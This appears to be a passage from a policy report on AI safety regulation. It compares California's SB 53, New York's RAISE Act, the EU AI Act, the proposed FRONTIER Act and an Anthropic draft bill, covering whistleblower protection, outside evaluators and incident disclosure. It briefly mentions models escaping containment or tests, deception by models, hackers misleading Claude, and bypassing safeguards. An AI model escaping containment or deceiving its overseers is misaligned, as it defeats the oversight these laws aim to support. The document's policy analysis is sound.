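AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with the laws that New York and Illinois have since enacted, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so nobody can judge compliance yet.

The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer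 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

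These rules could help officials much more than the public. The code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety documents only where necessary to reduce the risks. Readers can see which companies signed the code but can't judge the quality of the reports they send. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well companies comply.

### Protecting people who speak up or run tests

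SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a hidden model while fixing a server might have to rely on weaker general laws.

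SB 53 also protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists or groups like METR. European law protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when officials fail to act on a report. Such a rule gives officials a reason to respond and gives outside monitors a source if officials don't.

Outside testers have even less protection. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so a researcher who does this to find a flaw could lose their account or be sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research as computer crime. But companies can still sue, and because the policy was written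 for flaws in software security, it's unclear whether it covers a study of, say, deception by a model.

A company can't assume that everyone who attacks its model is a researcher. The Chinese hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Registering testers in advance would help a company tell researchers from hackers, but somebody else would have to keep the register, because the company could use it to turn away its critics.

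### What government institutes can test

Governments can test for some dangers that outsiders can't. A university team can't properly check whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because the correct answers are classified. America's nuclear weapons agency can, and has tested Claude for this.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024 they published joint reports on tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Outsiders can use such reports to compare official results with the company's own. But neither body has to publish every test, and developers can leave the agreements.

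The American centre also lacks a firm legal basis. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a president to close the centre, though Congress could still underfund it.

### Who may evaluate?

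In July 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to hire an outside verifier to judge whether their safety measures, including those for internal use, are good enough. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

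Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license verifiers. Applicants would have to disclose their funding, show they are independent of the AI industry and get their methods approved. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems.

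The bill also deals with some of the weaknesses in METR's arrangements. Developers would have to give verifiers unredacted records, and verifiers would have to state any important limits on their access. Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review in October 2026, though it chose not to.

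On 16 October, Politico published a different bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

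Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and spends three months interviewing staff, while another charges $500,000 and reads documents for a week. If both satisfy the law, a developer under pressure to release a model will be tempted to choose the second. Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants evaluators to compete, but the licence would set a minimum standard for all.

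A company spokesperson called the ideas in Anthropic's draft "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

One reasonable argument against licences is that a government able to license evaluators can refuse the ones it dislikes. President Trump's 2025 order against staff at SentinelOne, which employed one of his critics, shows that this worry is realistic. Licensing could also shrink a field that has few qualified people. But under the FRONTIER Act only official verifiers would need a licence, so groups such as Epoch AI could keep testing public models and publishing the results. That limit seems sensible, because official verdicts need a minimum standard that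 ordinary criticism doesn't.

The bills also differ on what happens after a warning. Both would require evaluators to tell the department about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluator's. The court requirement protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it could waste days in an emergency.

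Both bills would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's bill would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. The act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

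### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The testing must also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep its promise without changing what it already does.

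Other parts of the declaration could help outside monitors more. Signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would let outsiders compare companies. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no deadlines for these commitments.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) at first listed six governments and ten companies. A Dutch list the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine governments, and omitted Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

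### Secrets and government expertise

Companies have good reason to withhold trade secrets, and also full accounts of how a model escaped a test, which could help another model do the same. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact such material from the safety documents they publish, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for five years and send the department an unredacted copy. Outsiders would at least know that something was missing, and an official could check whether the justification was valid.

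But an office that holds every developer's secrets is an obvious target for spies. Russian hackers got into government departments through SolarWinds software, and an archive of safety failures at every major AI company would be at least as tempting a target. Officials could reduce the danger by inspecting the most sensitive records at the companies, without keeping copies.

Many incident reports could also become public after a delay. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it. A government could use a similar rule for AI incidents, releasing the date, the kind of harm and how long the developer took to notice, but withholding the method. Under such a rule, outsiders would have learned about the false tip to the Philadelphia police without learning how to send another.

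Another objection is that governments may treat outside monitors as a cheap substitute for their own experts. SB 53 partly supports this worry, since it leaves much of the checking to journalists and whistleblowers. If METR publishes a warning and no official understands it well enough to act, the warning will inform the public without making it safer. Licensing verifiers also requires government expertise, because officials have to be able to tell careful verifiers from careless ones.

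Experts are hard to keep because AI companies hire from the same small group. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its co-authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.
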